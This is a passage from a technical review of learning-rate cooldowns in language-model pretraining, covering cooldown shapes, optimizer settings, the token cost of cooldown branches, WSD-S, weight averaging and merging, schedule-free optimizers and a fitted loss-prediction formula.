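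Cooldown shapes that keep the rate high for longer give lower bias but higher variance, because the weights keep moving but don't settle. Dremov and colleagues showed this most clearly with "lowered linear" shapes, which immediately cut the rate to a fraction of the peak and then reduce it linearly. As they lowered the starting fraction, variance fell and bias rose.

The one-minus-square-root shape and the lowered linear shape, which starts at 70% of the peak, had the lowest totals, with the linear shape doing slightly better. They conclude that the square root has no special property and that any shape with a good balance will do. The table fits this conclusion, since the two shapes have nearly the same average rate, 0.33 and 0.35. The trade-off appeared again with a smaller model and a different dataset. If a developer plans to average several cooled models, a shape with higher variance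 works better.

Wen and colleagues derived their inverse-linear shape from the one-direction valley in the previous section. With V again for the average squared distance from the valley floor, γ for the curvature and σ for the noise, the learning rate that makes V as small as possible after the next step is:

η = γV / (γ²V + σ²)

If every step uses this rate, 1/V grows by γ²/σ² per step and 1/η grows by γ, so the inverse of the learning rate should rise in a straight line. For a model that has settled at the peak rate, the formula gives a first rate of half the peak. In theory, then, the rate should drop steeply at the start, and the two shapes that did best in Dremov and colleagues' tests both cut the rate by about half within the first quarter of the cooldown. Wen and colleagues started the inverse-linear curve at the full peak and ended it at a tenth of the peak. None of the studies here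 compared this curve directly with the square-root shape.

### How low the rate should go

Researchers disagree about whether the final learning rate should be zero. Wen and colleagues lowered it to a tenth of its peak, while Liu and colleagues and Dremov and colleagues lowered it to zero. In the one-direction valley, a model that settles at a tenth of the peak rate still has about a tenth of a raw checkpoint's extra loss.

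For cosine schedules, Hägele and colleagues found that lowering the final rate to zero or close to it reduced the loss enough to match the best cooled models. But on benchmarks, the cosine run that ended at zero scored 45.88, while the one that ended at a tenth of the peak rate scored 46.26. They suggest that the model stopped learning too early, and recommend choosing the peak and final rates separately. A gap of 0.38 points between two runs is weak evidence. The models with short cooldowns scored about the same as the better cosine run, so the problem may be the many steps that a full cosine schedule spends at very low rates.

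Liu and colleagues report that, in proxy runs for LLM-jp-4, changing the length of the cooldown had a substantially larger effect than choosing between the usual cosine minimum and zero for the final learning rate. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget for tests should try different lengths first. Whether a very low final rate makes a model harder to fine-tune is a separate question.

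### Optimizer settings during the cooldown

Dremov and colleagues kept the square-root shape and changed AdamW's two decay settings only during the cooldown, raising each to a power p. With p = 0.3, β₂, the decay setting for the average of squared gradients, rises from 0.95 to about 0.985, so the average covers about the last 65 steps instead of the last 20.

Changing the settings helped about as much as choosing a good shape. With both settings changed, the worst shape at p = 0.3 reached almost the same perplexity as the best shape at p = 1. When only β₂ was changed, surprisingly large values worked best. The gains stopped when p became too small, because the averages then covered so many past steps that they hardly updated during the cooldown. The ranking of the shapes stayed the same over the reasonable range of settings, so a developer can choose the shape first and tune β₂ afterwards.

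Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit on benchmarks when they raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.99. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens with a cosine schedule and kept the higher setting for the whole run, whereas Dremov and colleagues raised β₂ only in the cooldown of a much smaller model and looked only at validation loss. The effect could be real but specific to cooldowns, or too small to show up in benchmark scores. Raising β₂ only in the cooldown of a large model and scoring the model on benchmarks would help settle the question.

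If the final cooldown will use the original settings, a branch with a tuned β₂ may do better than the planned recipe would from the same checkpoint. The branch should copy the planned recipe exactly if the developer wants to estimate what that recipe would produce, and its cooldown should be tuned as well as possible if the developer wants to estimate the most the checkpoint could do.

### Steps or share of the run

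Researchers quote cooldowns as a percentage of the run, but the weights don't settle faster because the run was short. In the one-direction valley with the best possible learning rates, the extra loss after n steps of cooldown is close to:

extra loss = σ² / (2γn)

In this formula, the remaining extra loss doesn't depend on the length of the main run, and it halves when the cooldown doubles. Because σ² also halves when the batch doubles, the extra loss depends on the number of tokens in the cooldown.

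Counting tokens instead of steps helps reconcile results that look very different. Wen and colleagues' 10% cooldown for a 50-billion-token run had only about 1,250 steps, while the cooldown in Hägele and colleagues' long run had 10,000. But Wen and colleagues processed about 4 million tokens per step instead of 0.1 million, so their cooldown covered about 5 billion tokens and Hägele and colleagues' covered only 1 billion. Very few, very large steps are still not as good as many small ones. When Dremov and colleagues used larger batches in the cooldown with the same total tokens, perplexity got worse at large batch sizes, even though they adjusted the optimizer's averages to reach back over the same number of tokens.

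The length of the run still matters because it changes how much progress a longer cooldown gives up. Each step at a low learning rate gives up more progress early in training, when the model is learning quickly, than it does later. As a rough calculation, suppose that for a cooldown of n steps the extra loss is A/n and the lost progress is B × n, where B is proportional to how fast the loss is still falling. The total is lowest when n = √(A/B).

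If the loss due to limited data falls with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.28, B falls as the number of tokens to the power −1.28, and the best n grows as tokens to the power 0.64. A run ten times as long would then need a cooldown about 4.4 times as long, and the cooldown's share of the run would fall by more than half. If 20% is best for a run of 50,000 steps, this gives about 12% for 200,000 steps and 9% for 500,000. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent and a single steep direction, but a real model has many directions, and the flatter ones take longest to settle. The calculation is therefore worth trusting only for the trend that longer runs need more tokens of cooldown but a smaller share of the run.

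The published results mostly fit that trend. The share of training that the cooldown needed to match cosine fell from between 10% and 20% in Hägele and colleagues' short runs to about 5% in their long one. In Liu and colleagues' proxy runs at 500,000 steps, longer cooldowns kept helping, which suggests that matching a cosine run takes fewer steps than reaching the lowest possible loss. The cosine run is only a convenient reference, and a cooled model can improve beyond it.

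The cooldown needed differs between kinds of model, both in steps and as a share of the run. Belloni and colleagues' image classifier needed at least 35% of its run, or about 6,800 of 19,500 steps, going by its batch size and the number of passes through the data. Their language model cooled for around 1,100 of about 5,700 steps, or 20%. The image classifier was also far smaller and saw the same pictures 50 times, while the language model never finished one pass through its data. The paper doesn't establish which of these differences matters, and the 20% came from earlier work instead of a search for the minimum.

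For large language models, the safest approach is to cool copies of the main run for two different lengths, with both branches ending at the same token count, and compare their scores on a given skill. If the longer cooldown does clearly better, the shorter one underestimated the model, and the longer one may have too. If the scores agree, that is some evidence that the cooldown is long enough for that skill. Comparing loss alone wouldn't show this for a skill that depends on many correct steps in a row.

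### Results by study

The table gives each result against its cosine comparison, where there was one.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Length of run | Cooldown share | Remaining gap to cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 36 million | 1.4 to 2.9 billion tokens | 10% | None; loss equal or lower |
| Hu and colleagues | 36 million | 2.9 billion tokens | 2.5% | Worse than a 10% cooldown |
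| Hägele and colleagues | 124 million | 1.5 to 5 billion tokens | 10–20% | None; gains level off near 20% |
| Hägele and colleagues | 33 to 360 million | 0.3 to 10 billion tokens | 20% | About 0.2 or less in perplexity, by the fitted line |
| Hägele and colleagues | Small | 20 billion tokens | 5% | Almost none, against an untuned cosine |
| Hägele and colleagues | 1 billion | 100 billion tokens | 20% | 0.03 to 0.06 benchmark points |
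| Hägele and colleagues | 8 billion | 12 billion tokens | 20% | None visible in training perplexity |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | 50 to 200 billion tokens | 10% | At most 0.006 in loss, with the main run resuming from cooled models |
| Belloni and colleagues | 334,000 (image classifier) | 50 passes through the data | 35% | None; shorter cooldowns fell short |
| Liu and colleagues | Proxy model | About 0.4 trillion tokens | 20% | None; lower loss than cosine |
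| Liu and colleagues | Proxy model | About 2 trillion tokens | Several lengths | None for long cooldowns; longer was better |
| Liu and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens | 10%, 5% and 3.3% | Unknown; no cosine run to compare |

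## What do the branches cost?

A few well-spaced cooldown branches add roughly 4% to 25% to the tokens a developer trains on. The increase depends mainly on how late the branches leave the main run and how long they cool. A developer can avoid the extra tokens by continuing the main run from the cooled model, but the main run then makes slightly less progress. Branches also require accelerators, waiting time and tests, which a token count leaves out.

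### The token cost

Suppose a branch leaves the main run after n tokens and spends a share c of its own total length cooling. Its total length is n/(1 − c), so the cooldown costs:

cooldown tokens = c × n / (1 − c)

A branch that leaves the main run after n tokens needs n/9 more tokens if the cooldown is 10% of all the tokens the branched model trains on, and n/4 more if it is 20%. With a 20% cooldown, a branch that leaves at 8 trillion tokens therefore takes 2 trillion more, while one that leaves at 1 trillion takes only 0.25 trillion.

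Early branches take little compute, so a developer can space branches by a constant factor. In a main run of N tokens, branches at every doubling leave at N/2, N/4, N/8 and so on. These branch points add up to just under N, so all the branches together use about c/(1 − c) of the main run's compute. Branches at every fourfold increase leave at N/4, N/16 and so on, which add up to N/3, so they use a third as much. Equal spacing uses far more compute because most of the branches leave late.

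| Branches leave the main run | Extra tokens at c = 0.1 | Extra tokens at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At every fourfold increase | 4% of the run | 8% |
| At every doubling | 11% | 25% |
| At every tenth of the run (nine branches) | 50% | 113% |

When branches are spaced by doublings, the last one starts halfway through the run, and the developer sees no other cooled model until the end. One more branch at three quarters of the run adds another 8% to the compute at c = 0.1, or 19% at c = 0.2.

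A developer can also cool every branch for the same number of steps. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), a paper on how long warmup should last, cools copies of a model for 5,000 steps each, starting after 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps of training. The five cooldowns total 25,000 steps, compared with 62,000 if each had made up 20% of its branch. But the cooldown makes up 38% of the first branch and only 4% of the last, so the last branch is the most likely to fall short of what its checkpoint could do.

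A shrinking share may still be right for long runs. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) proves, for an idealised model of training, that the best share falls as a power of the run's length, with an exponent that works out at less than a half. Later branches may then need relatively less compute than a fixed c implies.

A developer choosing between two training settings can often compare raw checkpoints without running branches. In the warmup paper, the warmup length with the lowest validation loss before a cooldown was still the best one afterwards in 22 of 30 cases. A branch is still necessary for estimating how capable the model is.

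### The cost in two real runs

Each 100,000-step cooldown in the LLM-jp-4 run took about 210 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues did not keep the branches that ended at 2.1 and 4.2 trillion tokens, which together added 420 billion tokens, or 6.7% of the 6.3-trillion-token first phase and 4% of all pretraining. The third branch added no extra tokens because the second phase started from it.

If each branch had cooled for a tenth of its length, the first two would have used 0.63 trillion tokens, or 10% of the phase. Cooling for a fixed length took a third fewer tokens.

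The team used about 16 times as many tokens to choose its training data as it used on the two discarded branches. It compared 13 mixtures by training a model with 7.7 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of each, and later continued a checkpoint of the main run in eight different ways for 210 billion tokens each. Together these experiments took about 6.9 trillion tokens.

The gravitational-wave model in *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* follows the doubling pattern with c = 0.2. Its main run lasts 64 epochs, which here are simply equal slices of the run, and copies leave it after epochs 4, 8, 16 and 32:

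| Branch leaves after epoch | Epochs of cooling | Branch ends at epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 32 | 8 | 40 |

The four cooldowns together take 15 epochs, or 23% of the main run, close to the 25% from the formula. Training four models of those lengths from scratch would have taken 75 epochs. In the configurations where the main run takes 32 hours on one A100 GPU, the branches add about 7.5 hours.

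Some of these branches were useful as final models. In three of the five configurations that allow a comparison, the branch from epoch 32 reached a lower loss than the 64-epoch run and became the reported result. The gaps were small and each configuration had only one run, so they could be due to chance. Even so, they suggest that the last 24 epochs of training helped little in those cases.

### WSD-S: continuing from the cooled model

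The training done in an ordinary branch does not carry over to the main run, which resumes from the checkpoint saved before the cooldown. Wen and colleagues propose a variant called WSD-S (S for simplified), in which the developer cools the main run itself, saves and tests the result, then returns the learning rate straight to its peak and continues training from the cooled model.

The paper's example has three target lengths of 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps (50, 100 and 200 billion tokens), with a cooldown over the last 10% of each. Three separate cosine runs take 87,500 steps in total. One WSD run with two extra branches takes 53,750 steps, because the branches add 1,250 and 2,500. WSD-S takes 50,000 steps.

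Wen and colleagues' cooldown averages about 26% of the peak learning rate, so by the river-valley theory a cooldown step makes about a quarter of the progress of a step at the peak. WSD-S therefore recovers only about a quarter of the training that the two early cooldowns would otherwise waste. The main run still loses about 2,800 steps of progress, and the model at step 50,000 has travelled about 6% less far than one from an uninterrupted run.

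The measured advantage of WSD-S is small too. Wen and colleagues compared the two methods at equal total computation, with WSD-S running to 53,750 steps. Both spend 45,000 steps at the peak rate, and the early cooldowns give WSD-S only about 2% more progress. In the longest comparison, at about 200 billion tokens, WSD-S had the lower loss at all four model sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. It did worse only with the smallest model at 25,000 steps. These results, like the close match with separate cosine runs, cover only loss on fairly small models, so they don't show how repeated cooling affects particular skills.

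WSD-S works even though restarting a finished cosine run at a high rate works badly. Wen and colleagues compared the two methods on a model with 0.6 billion weights, trained for 50 billion tokens and then for 50 billion more. Two cosine schedules in a row ended with a loss 0.04 higher than WSD-S, although both methods raise the learning rate in the middle. When they swapped the schedules used in the second half, the models that had started with WSD-S still did better. They suggest that a long stretch at low rates harms later training, while a short cooldown doesn't. This is a reason to keep the cooldown short if training will continue from the cooled model.

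### Marin's periodic cooldowns

Marin, an open project that documents how it builds its language models, used WSD-S for the first 2.7 trillion tokens of training an 8-billion-parameter model, partly to track the model's progress. Cooldowns took up a tenth of the steps in this phase. Marin ran a 1,000-step cooldown in every 10,000 steps until step 200,000, then a 2,000-step cooldown in every 20,000. At about 4.2 million tokens per step, the phase had around 640,000 steps and about 40 cooldowns.

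The team lengthened the cooldowns because the validation losses weren't improving much. The longer cooldowns lowered the loss on text similar to the training data but raised it on several other collections, including posts from Reddit and Twitter. The team traced the increase to formatting. Some of the test texts, unlike the training texts, ended with a space, and the longer cooldowns lowered the probability the model gave to that space. A developer who sees a score get worse after a cooldown should check the test's format before concluding that the model has lost a skill.

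These checks took little compute because each cooldown was short. The longer ones covered about 8 billion tokens, which was 0.3% of the run by the end of the phase, compared with 3.3% for the last LLM-jp-4 branch. They were probably long enough to show whether the model was improving, but too short to show how good a fully cooled model would have been.

When it moved to a larger cluster, the project switched to ordinary WSD and tracked progress with a running average of the weights instead. It later cooled the model over 1 trillion tokens, then, with time left, raised the learning rate tenfold within 2,000 steps. The team expected a large spike in the loss, but it rose only briefly and settled slightly below its level before the cooldown, possibly because the training data changed at the same time. The finished model averaged 66.6 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama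 3.1 model of the same size, so cooling and reheating did not prevent a good result. There was no comparison run without these steps, so it is unknown whether they made the final model worse.

### Accelerators and delay

A developer can cool a copy of the model on the main run's accelerators, which pauses the main run, or on additional accelerators. If the LLM-jp-4 branches had used the main run's machines, a 100-day first phase would have taken almost a week longer. With WSD-S, the cooldown always occupies the main run's machines.

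A branch is simple to run as a separate job. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trains models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, starts its final cooldown by loading the last stable-phase checkpoint into a new job with its own learning-rate schedule. A test branch could start the same way. The cooldown of the 1-billion-weight model used 128 parallel processes for 5,000 steps.

The fewer accelerators a branch has, the further the main run advances before the branch finishes. At the main run's speed, a branch with c = 0.2 takes a quarter of the time the run has already taken, so one that starts after 80 days finishes 20 days later. By then the main run has processed as many tokens as the cooled model. If the branch trains at a quarter of that speed, it takes 80 days, and the main run has doubled its tokens before anyone can test the cooled model. A slow branch therefore gives little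 warning of a dangerous skill that is developing quickly.

Extra accelerators shorten the wait for a branch only up to a point. Liu and colleagues found that a batch of 256 sequences gave better scores per token than 512, but they could not spread the smaller batch efficiently over their processors. The same limit applies to a branch, because using a different batch size from the main run would change the cooldown's result.

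### Money and storage

Cooldowns with the same number of tokens can also require different amounts of computation. The second LLM-jp-4 model has 32.1 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, so a cooldown of 210 billion tokens should take less than half as much computation as it would on the 8.6-billion-weight model.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, puts the cost of pretraining on 50 billion tokens at about $4,765 in computing credits, over 147.7 hours. The final cooldown covered 6.5 billion of those tokens, so it cost a little over $600 and took about 19 hours. If cost is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, one LLM-jp-4 branch would cost about $69,000. This estimate is rough because Agaram was trained on a single machine, and prices and efficiency differ on a large cluster.

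A branch needs more storage than an ordinary test, because the saved copy must include the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Marin kept the weights and both of AdamW's averages as 4-byte numbers, so each weight took 12 bytes and 8 billion weights took about 96 gigabytes. It saved a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps. The tokens and batch sizes of each phase imply about 1.4 million steps in the whole run, so these checkpoints would fill roughly 7 terabytes. At 12 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 12 terabytes for each checkpoint.

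Developers need many of these checkpoints anyway, in case something fails. One run of the gravitational-wave model broke down at epoch 51, just before its cooldown, and its developers resumed from a checkpoint saved at epoch 44. The Agaram team lost the final checkpoint of an earlier model when a machine shut down.

### Tests

Each cooled model has to be tested separately, and tests of dangerous skills often require a model that follows instructions. The extra training to make it do so can be small. Marin fine-tuned its finished model on about 5.4 billion tokens, less than 3% of the number used in one LLM-jp-4 cooldown.

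The tests can cost more than the training. The gravitational-wave researchers compared their model with a slower statistical method on 128 fixed examples per configuration. In the configuration with four signals per example, the slower method took 4.3 to 5.4 hours per example on two processor cores, or at least 1,100 core-hours in total. Because the examples never changed, the researchers could reuse these results for every branch. A developer can similarly measure how well human experts do on a fixed set of tasks once, then give the same tasks to every cooled model. But the developer must repeat for each branch any test in which people work with the model, such as a trial of whether it helps beginners.

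## Can weight averaging or a fitted formula replace the cooldown?

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints removes much of the noise that a cooldown removes, and it takes no extra training. In two comparisons on runs of more than a trillion tokens, the averaged model roughly matched or beat a real cooldown on standard benchmarks. A formula fitted to a few short runs can also predict the loss through a cooldown, with an average error of about 0.005 on small models. Both methods are good enough for frequent estimates during training, but there is too little evidence to rely on them for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill.

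### Why averaging imitates a lower learning rate

Suppose the steep direction in the earlier valley has a curvature of 1, so that a model at distance y from the floor has an extra loss of y²/2. A checkpoint at 0.3 then has an extra loss of 0.045, and a later one at −0.2 has an extra loss of 0.020. Averaging their weights gives a model at 0.05, where the extra loss is only 0.00125. The average does this well because the two checkpoints happen to lie on opposite sides of the floor. If the second were at +0.2, the average would be at 0.25, with an extra loss of 0.031, barely below the two checkpoints' mean of 0.0325.

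If k checkpoints have unrelated positions, averaging their weights reduces the expected extra loss to 1/k of a single checkpoint's. At a learning rate of 0.1, the extra loss in this valley is about 0.026, so averaging ten checkpoints reduces it to about 0.0026, almost exactly what a learning rate of 0.01 would give.

The average is also further back along the river, because the older checkpoints have not moved as far. The table adds such an average, made from ten checkpoints 50 steps apart, to the invented Run A from the river-valley example.

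| Model | River component | Hill component | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw checkpoint at step 1,000 | 2.9900 | 0.0263 | 3.0163 |
| Average of ten checkpoints, steps 550 to 1,000 | 2.9922 | 0.0027 | 2.9949 |
| Copy cooled until step 1,100 | 2.9899 | 0.0057 | 2.9956 |

The average does well here because the weights' position in a steep direction loses most of its correlation with earlier positions within a few dozen steps. In a flatter direction, with a curvature of 0.01, the positions of checkpoints 50 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.95, so the same ten-checkpoint average removes only about 15% of the extra loss. A longer window would remove more, but it would put the average further behind on the river.

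*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) derives the condition for this gain by comparing the averaged model's loss with the mean loss of the checkpoints. It suggests that the averaged model more easily achieves the lower loss when the checkpoints deviate from the minimum in opposing directions. In a bowl-shaped region, the averaged model always has the lower loss if the checkpoints differ at all, and opposing directions only make the gain larger. But a developer cares whether the averaged model beats the latest checkpoint, which depends on how far the older ones lag behind it.

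Many developers keep a running average of the weights instead of storing separate checkpoints. At each step, an exponential moving average (EMA) follows the rule:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

In a study of image generators, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work out how much of the bouncing remains in an EMA. (The first author is Chuyu Hu, not the Hu of MiniCPM.) With b = 1 − ηγ, where γ is the curvature, the remaining share is:

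remaining share = (1 − β)(1 + βb) / ((1 + β)(1 − βb))

With β = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the EMA removes about 91% of the extra loss in a direction with curvature 1 but only about 9% in a direction with curvature 0.01.

They also prove that averaging can't always reach the bottom of the valley, no matter how many checkpoints are averaged. If one side of the valley is steeper than the other, the weights spend more time on the gentler side, so their average is offset from the bottom. Only a lower learning rate shrinks that offset. In their example function, with moderate asymmetry and the same learning rate and noise as above, the offset adds only about 0.0001 to the loss.

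### Choosing merge weights to copy a given cooldown

An average can weight some checkpoints more than others. *WSM* (warmup-stable-merge), by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group and Renmin University of China, shows how much weight to give each checkpoint so that the merged model imitates a particular cooldown.

Number the checkpoints from 0, the oldest, to k, the newest, and let c₀ to cₖ be their merge weights, which add up to 1. Checkpoint 3 contains all the training up to checkpoint 0 plus the first, second and third stretches after it. The merged model therefore contains the i-th stretch scaled by the total weight of all checkpoints from i onwards:

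wᵢ = cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₖ

Scaling a stretch of training by wᵢ resembles running it at wᵢ times the learning rate. To copy a cooldown, a developer picks the falling sequence w₁ to wₖ and solves for the merge weights:

cₖ = wₖ, cᵢ = wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁, c₀ = 1 − w₁

For five checkpoints, the linear and one-minus-square-root cooldowns give:

| Checkpoint | Linear: scale of the stretch before it | Linear: merge weight | Square root: scale of the stretch before it | Square root: merge weight |
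|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (oldest) | – | 0.2 | – | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.553 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.120 |
| 4 (newest) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.106 |

A plain average of checkpoints mimics a linear cooldown. An exponential moving average gives the newest checkpoints the most weight, so it mimics a learning rate that stays high and drops only at the end.

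The imitation is approximate because a real cooldown changes the gradients as well as the step sizes. In a cooling branch, each gradient comes from weights that have settled a little, whereas the merge rescales steps the model took before its weights had settled. Tian and colleagues leave out this difference by assuming that the updates are independent, and they also ignore the optimizer's state.

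### WSM against real cooldowns

Tian and colleagues tested the method on Ling-mini, which has 16.3 billion weights and uses about 1.4 billion of them for each token. They trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then split the run in two for another 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They cooled one copy along the one-minus-square-root curve. They kept the other at the constant rate and merged its checkpoints, which were saved every 25 billion tokens. The average benchmark scores were 62.67 for the cooled model, 63.01 for an EMA-style merge, 63.95 for a plain average and 64.06 for a merge that copied the square-root curve.

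The merged models scored up to 1.4 points higher than the cooled one. But Tian and colleagues report the best-scoring checkpoint of each method, and merging gave them more candidates because they could vary the number of checkpoints merged. The cooled model also had the lower loss, 0.675 against 0.697. They take the better scores as a sign that merging generalizes better, though a single run of each kind can't establish that. Using a merged model to estimate a cooled model's performance can therefore give benchmark scores that are slightly too high and a loss that is also too high.

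The span of training that the merge covers mattered more than the number of checkpoints or the gap between them. Longer spans helped, with diminishing returns. Within a span of 80 billion tokens, a merge of eight checkpoints scored 1.8 to 2.9 points higher than a single raw checkpoint in general knowledge, mathematics, code and professional knowledge. A merge of two scored 0.6 to 1.9 points higher. The flat directions in the worked example suggest why the span matters. Checkpoints close together in time share most of their displacement along these directions, so adding more of them cancels little of it.

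The experiment closest to a developer's needs used the earlier part of the run. Tian and colleagues started cooldowns of 100 billion tokens at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, and compared each cooled model with a merged one, made by averaging four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. They report that the merged models' scores closely followed the cooled models' scores, and recommend merging as a replacement for the branches. They show this in a chart and don't state the size of the differences. Their cooldowns were also short, at about 5% of the tokens trained before the first branch and 1% of those before the last. If a longer cooldown would have scored higher, the merged models fell short of that score too.

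### Do merged checkpoints predict the cooled score?

Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that merging checkpoints from constant-learning-rate training "enables accurate prediction of annealing behavior". They describe the method as a way to simulate performance after a cooldown using little compute.

They tested this directly only once, by copying a model with 13 billion weights, 1.3 billion of them used for each token, after 1.4 trillion tokens of training. They cooled one copy's learning rate over 250 billion tokens and kept the other's constant. Early on, merged checkpoints from the constant-rate copy clearly beat the cooling copy, as expected, because the cooling copy's learning rate was still high. Later the two were comparable. One split, shown in a chart without an error figure, is far too little evidence for the claim that merging matches a cooled model at any point in training.

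There is more evidence that merging improves on raw checkpoints. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, merging raised the score of the 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6 and of a 100-billion-weight model from 54.3 to 61.6. Gains on some other tests were smaller, possibly because the larger models were already close to the maximum.

Early in training, at 204 billion tokens, merging checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave a lower score than the raw checkpoint, because the model was still changing quickly and the older checkpoints made the average worse. The best spacing grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for the smallest model to about 80 billion for the one with 100 billion weights. Ten checkpoints at that spacing span 720 billion tokens, so their average lies about 360 billion tokens behind the main run. If a skill appears quickly, such an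 average will show it late.

### Where averaging falls short

Hägele and colleagues found in 2024 that weight averaging narrowed the gap to a cooled model but did not close it. Later results are more favourable to averaging in some settings but not in others.

In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked for a training method that gives a good model at every point in training, without a planned end. They trained language models of 150 and 300 million weights and tuned a separate cosine schedule for each run length. They call the curve of best losses across run lengths the cosine envelope. A single long run at a constant learning rate, evaluated using an average of its weights, stayed close to this curve throughout. So did a run whose learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. The runs were up to 32 times as long as Hoffmann and colleagues'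 scaling law recommends for models of that size, but the models are small and the comparison covers only loss.

Tuning may explain part of the difference from Hägele and colleagues. Meterez and colleagues advise choosing settings so that the averaged model does well at many checkpoints, and suggest keeping several EMAs with averaging windows of different lengths. A developer who has tuned a run for its final cooldown may not get an equally good averaged model from it.

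Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, show that the best final learning rate depends on whether the developer averages checkpoints. They trained small language models with cooldowns that ended at 5%, 10% or 15% of the peak rate, running each cooldown five times with the data in different orders. With the final weights alone, ending at 15% gave a loss 0.0038 bits per byte of text higher than ending at 5%. The higher final rate was better when they blended the final weights with an average of recent checkpoints.

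When the cooldown ended at 5%, blending 40% of the average into the final weights lowered the loss by 0.0008, while using the average alone raised it by 0.0007. The cooldown had already removed most of the noise, so the average alone lost more by including older checkpoints than it gained by reducing noise further. A developer who cools a branch almost to zero should therefore test its final weights, or mix in only a little of the average.

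The diffusion study by Hu, Chen and colleagues compares averaging with cooldown branches most directly, but on images. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and developers usually train them at a constant learning rate and test an EMA of the weights. The team trained a 675-million-weight model this way and started five branches at different points, each with a 40,000-step cosine cooldown to 1% of the peak learning rate. They scored the results with FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

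| Model at step 400,000 | FID |
|---|---|
| Cooled from step 360,000, final weights | 9.49 |
| Constant rate, EMA | 9.21 |
| Cooled from step 360,000, EMA | 9.12 |
| Schedule-free training | 9.05 |

In the image diffusion experiments, averaging beat a cooldown of 10% of the run, and doing both beat either one alone at four of the five branch points. Tian and colleagues found no such benefit in their language model, whether they merged checkpoints from within a cooldown or cooled a merged model. The two results may differ because of the kind of model or because the diffusion team's cooldowns left more noise for the EMA to remove. The image results are a reason not to treat a cooled branch as the best model a checkpoint can produce, but they provide little evidence about the size of the performance gap between an averaged language model and a cooled one.

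### Schedule-free optimizers

A schedule-free optimizer builds the averaging into training itself. It keeps two sets of weights: z, which moves at the full learning rate, and x, the running average of every z so far. In its simplest form, step t does the following:

y = (1 − β) × z + β × x

new z = z − η × gradient at y

new x = x + (new z − x) / (t + 1)

The optimizer computes the gradient at y, a point between x and z. Because x averages z over an ever longer stretch of training, x becomes steadier while z keeps moving fast. A developer can test x at any time without running a cooldown branch.

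Results for this method are mixed. In the diffusion study, it beat the usual EMA at every checkpoint from step 320,000 to step 400,000 and again at step 800,000, and it stayed stable at a learning rate where ordinary AdamW broke down after about 219,000 steps. For language models, *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites Hägele and colleagues' finding that it did worse than WSD. The main run also has to be trained with this method, so it doesn't help a developer whose run already uses WSD.

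### The multi-power law

Luo and colleagues take a different approach and predict the loss from the learning rate alone. Their formula gives the loss at step t for any schedule that only lowers the rate after warmup:

loss(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−a) − D(t)

D(t) = B × Σ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × G(ηₖ^(−c) × Sₖ(t)), summed over k from 1 to t

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−b)

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, Sₖ(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t, and S_W is the sum over the warmup. L₀, A, B, C, a, b and c are fitted parameters.

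The first line represents progress along the river. It resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with the sum of the learning rates in place of the number of tokens. The term D is the extra drop in loss from lowering the rate. Each cut in the rate eventually lowers the loss by B times the size of the cut, and G is the fraction of that drop reached so far. In a simplified model with many directions, B is a quarter of the total gradient noise, which agrees with the excess loss of ησ²/4 per steep direction in the river-valley calculation.

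The loss falls slowly after the learning rate is cut because flatter directions take longer to settle. Luo and colleagues cut the rate to 30% of its peak after 8,000 steps in one experiment and fitted a curve to the drop in loss. That curve (with a sign corrected in its printed exponent) gives a drop of 0.048 after 100 steps, 0.072 after 1,000, 0.081 after 3,000 and eventually 0.13. An exponential curve, which a single steep direction would produce, fitted worse. The slow later decline is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that longer cooldowns kept helping.

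Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to three runs for each model size: 24,000 steps at a constant rate, 24,000 steps with a cosine schedule, and 16,000 steps with a single cut to 30% of the peak rate. They then predicted the loss curves of schedules they had left out of the fit: two WSD runs with different cooldown shapes, single cuts to 10% and 60%, and constant and cosine runs three times as long.

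| Model size (weights) | Average error in loss | Average error, relative | Worst error, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0039 | 0.12% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 0.13% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 0.19% | 0.70% |

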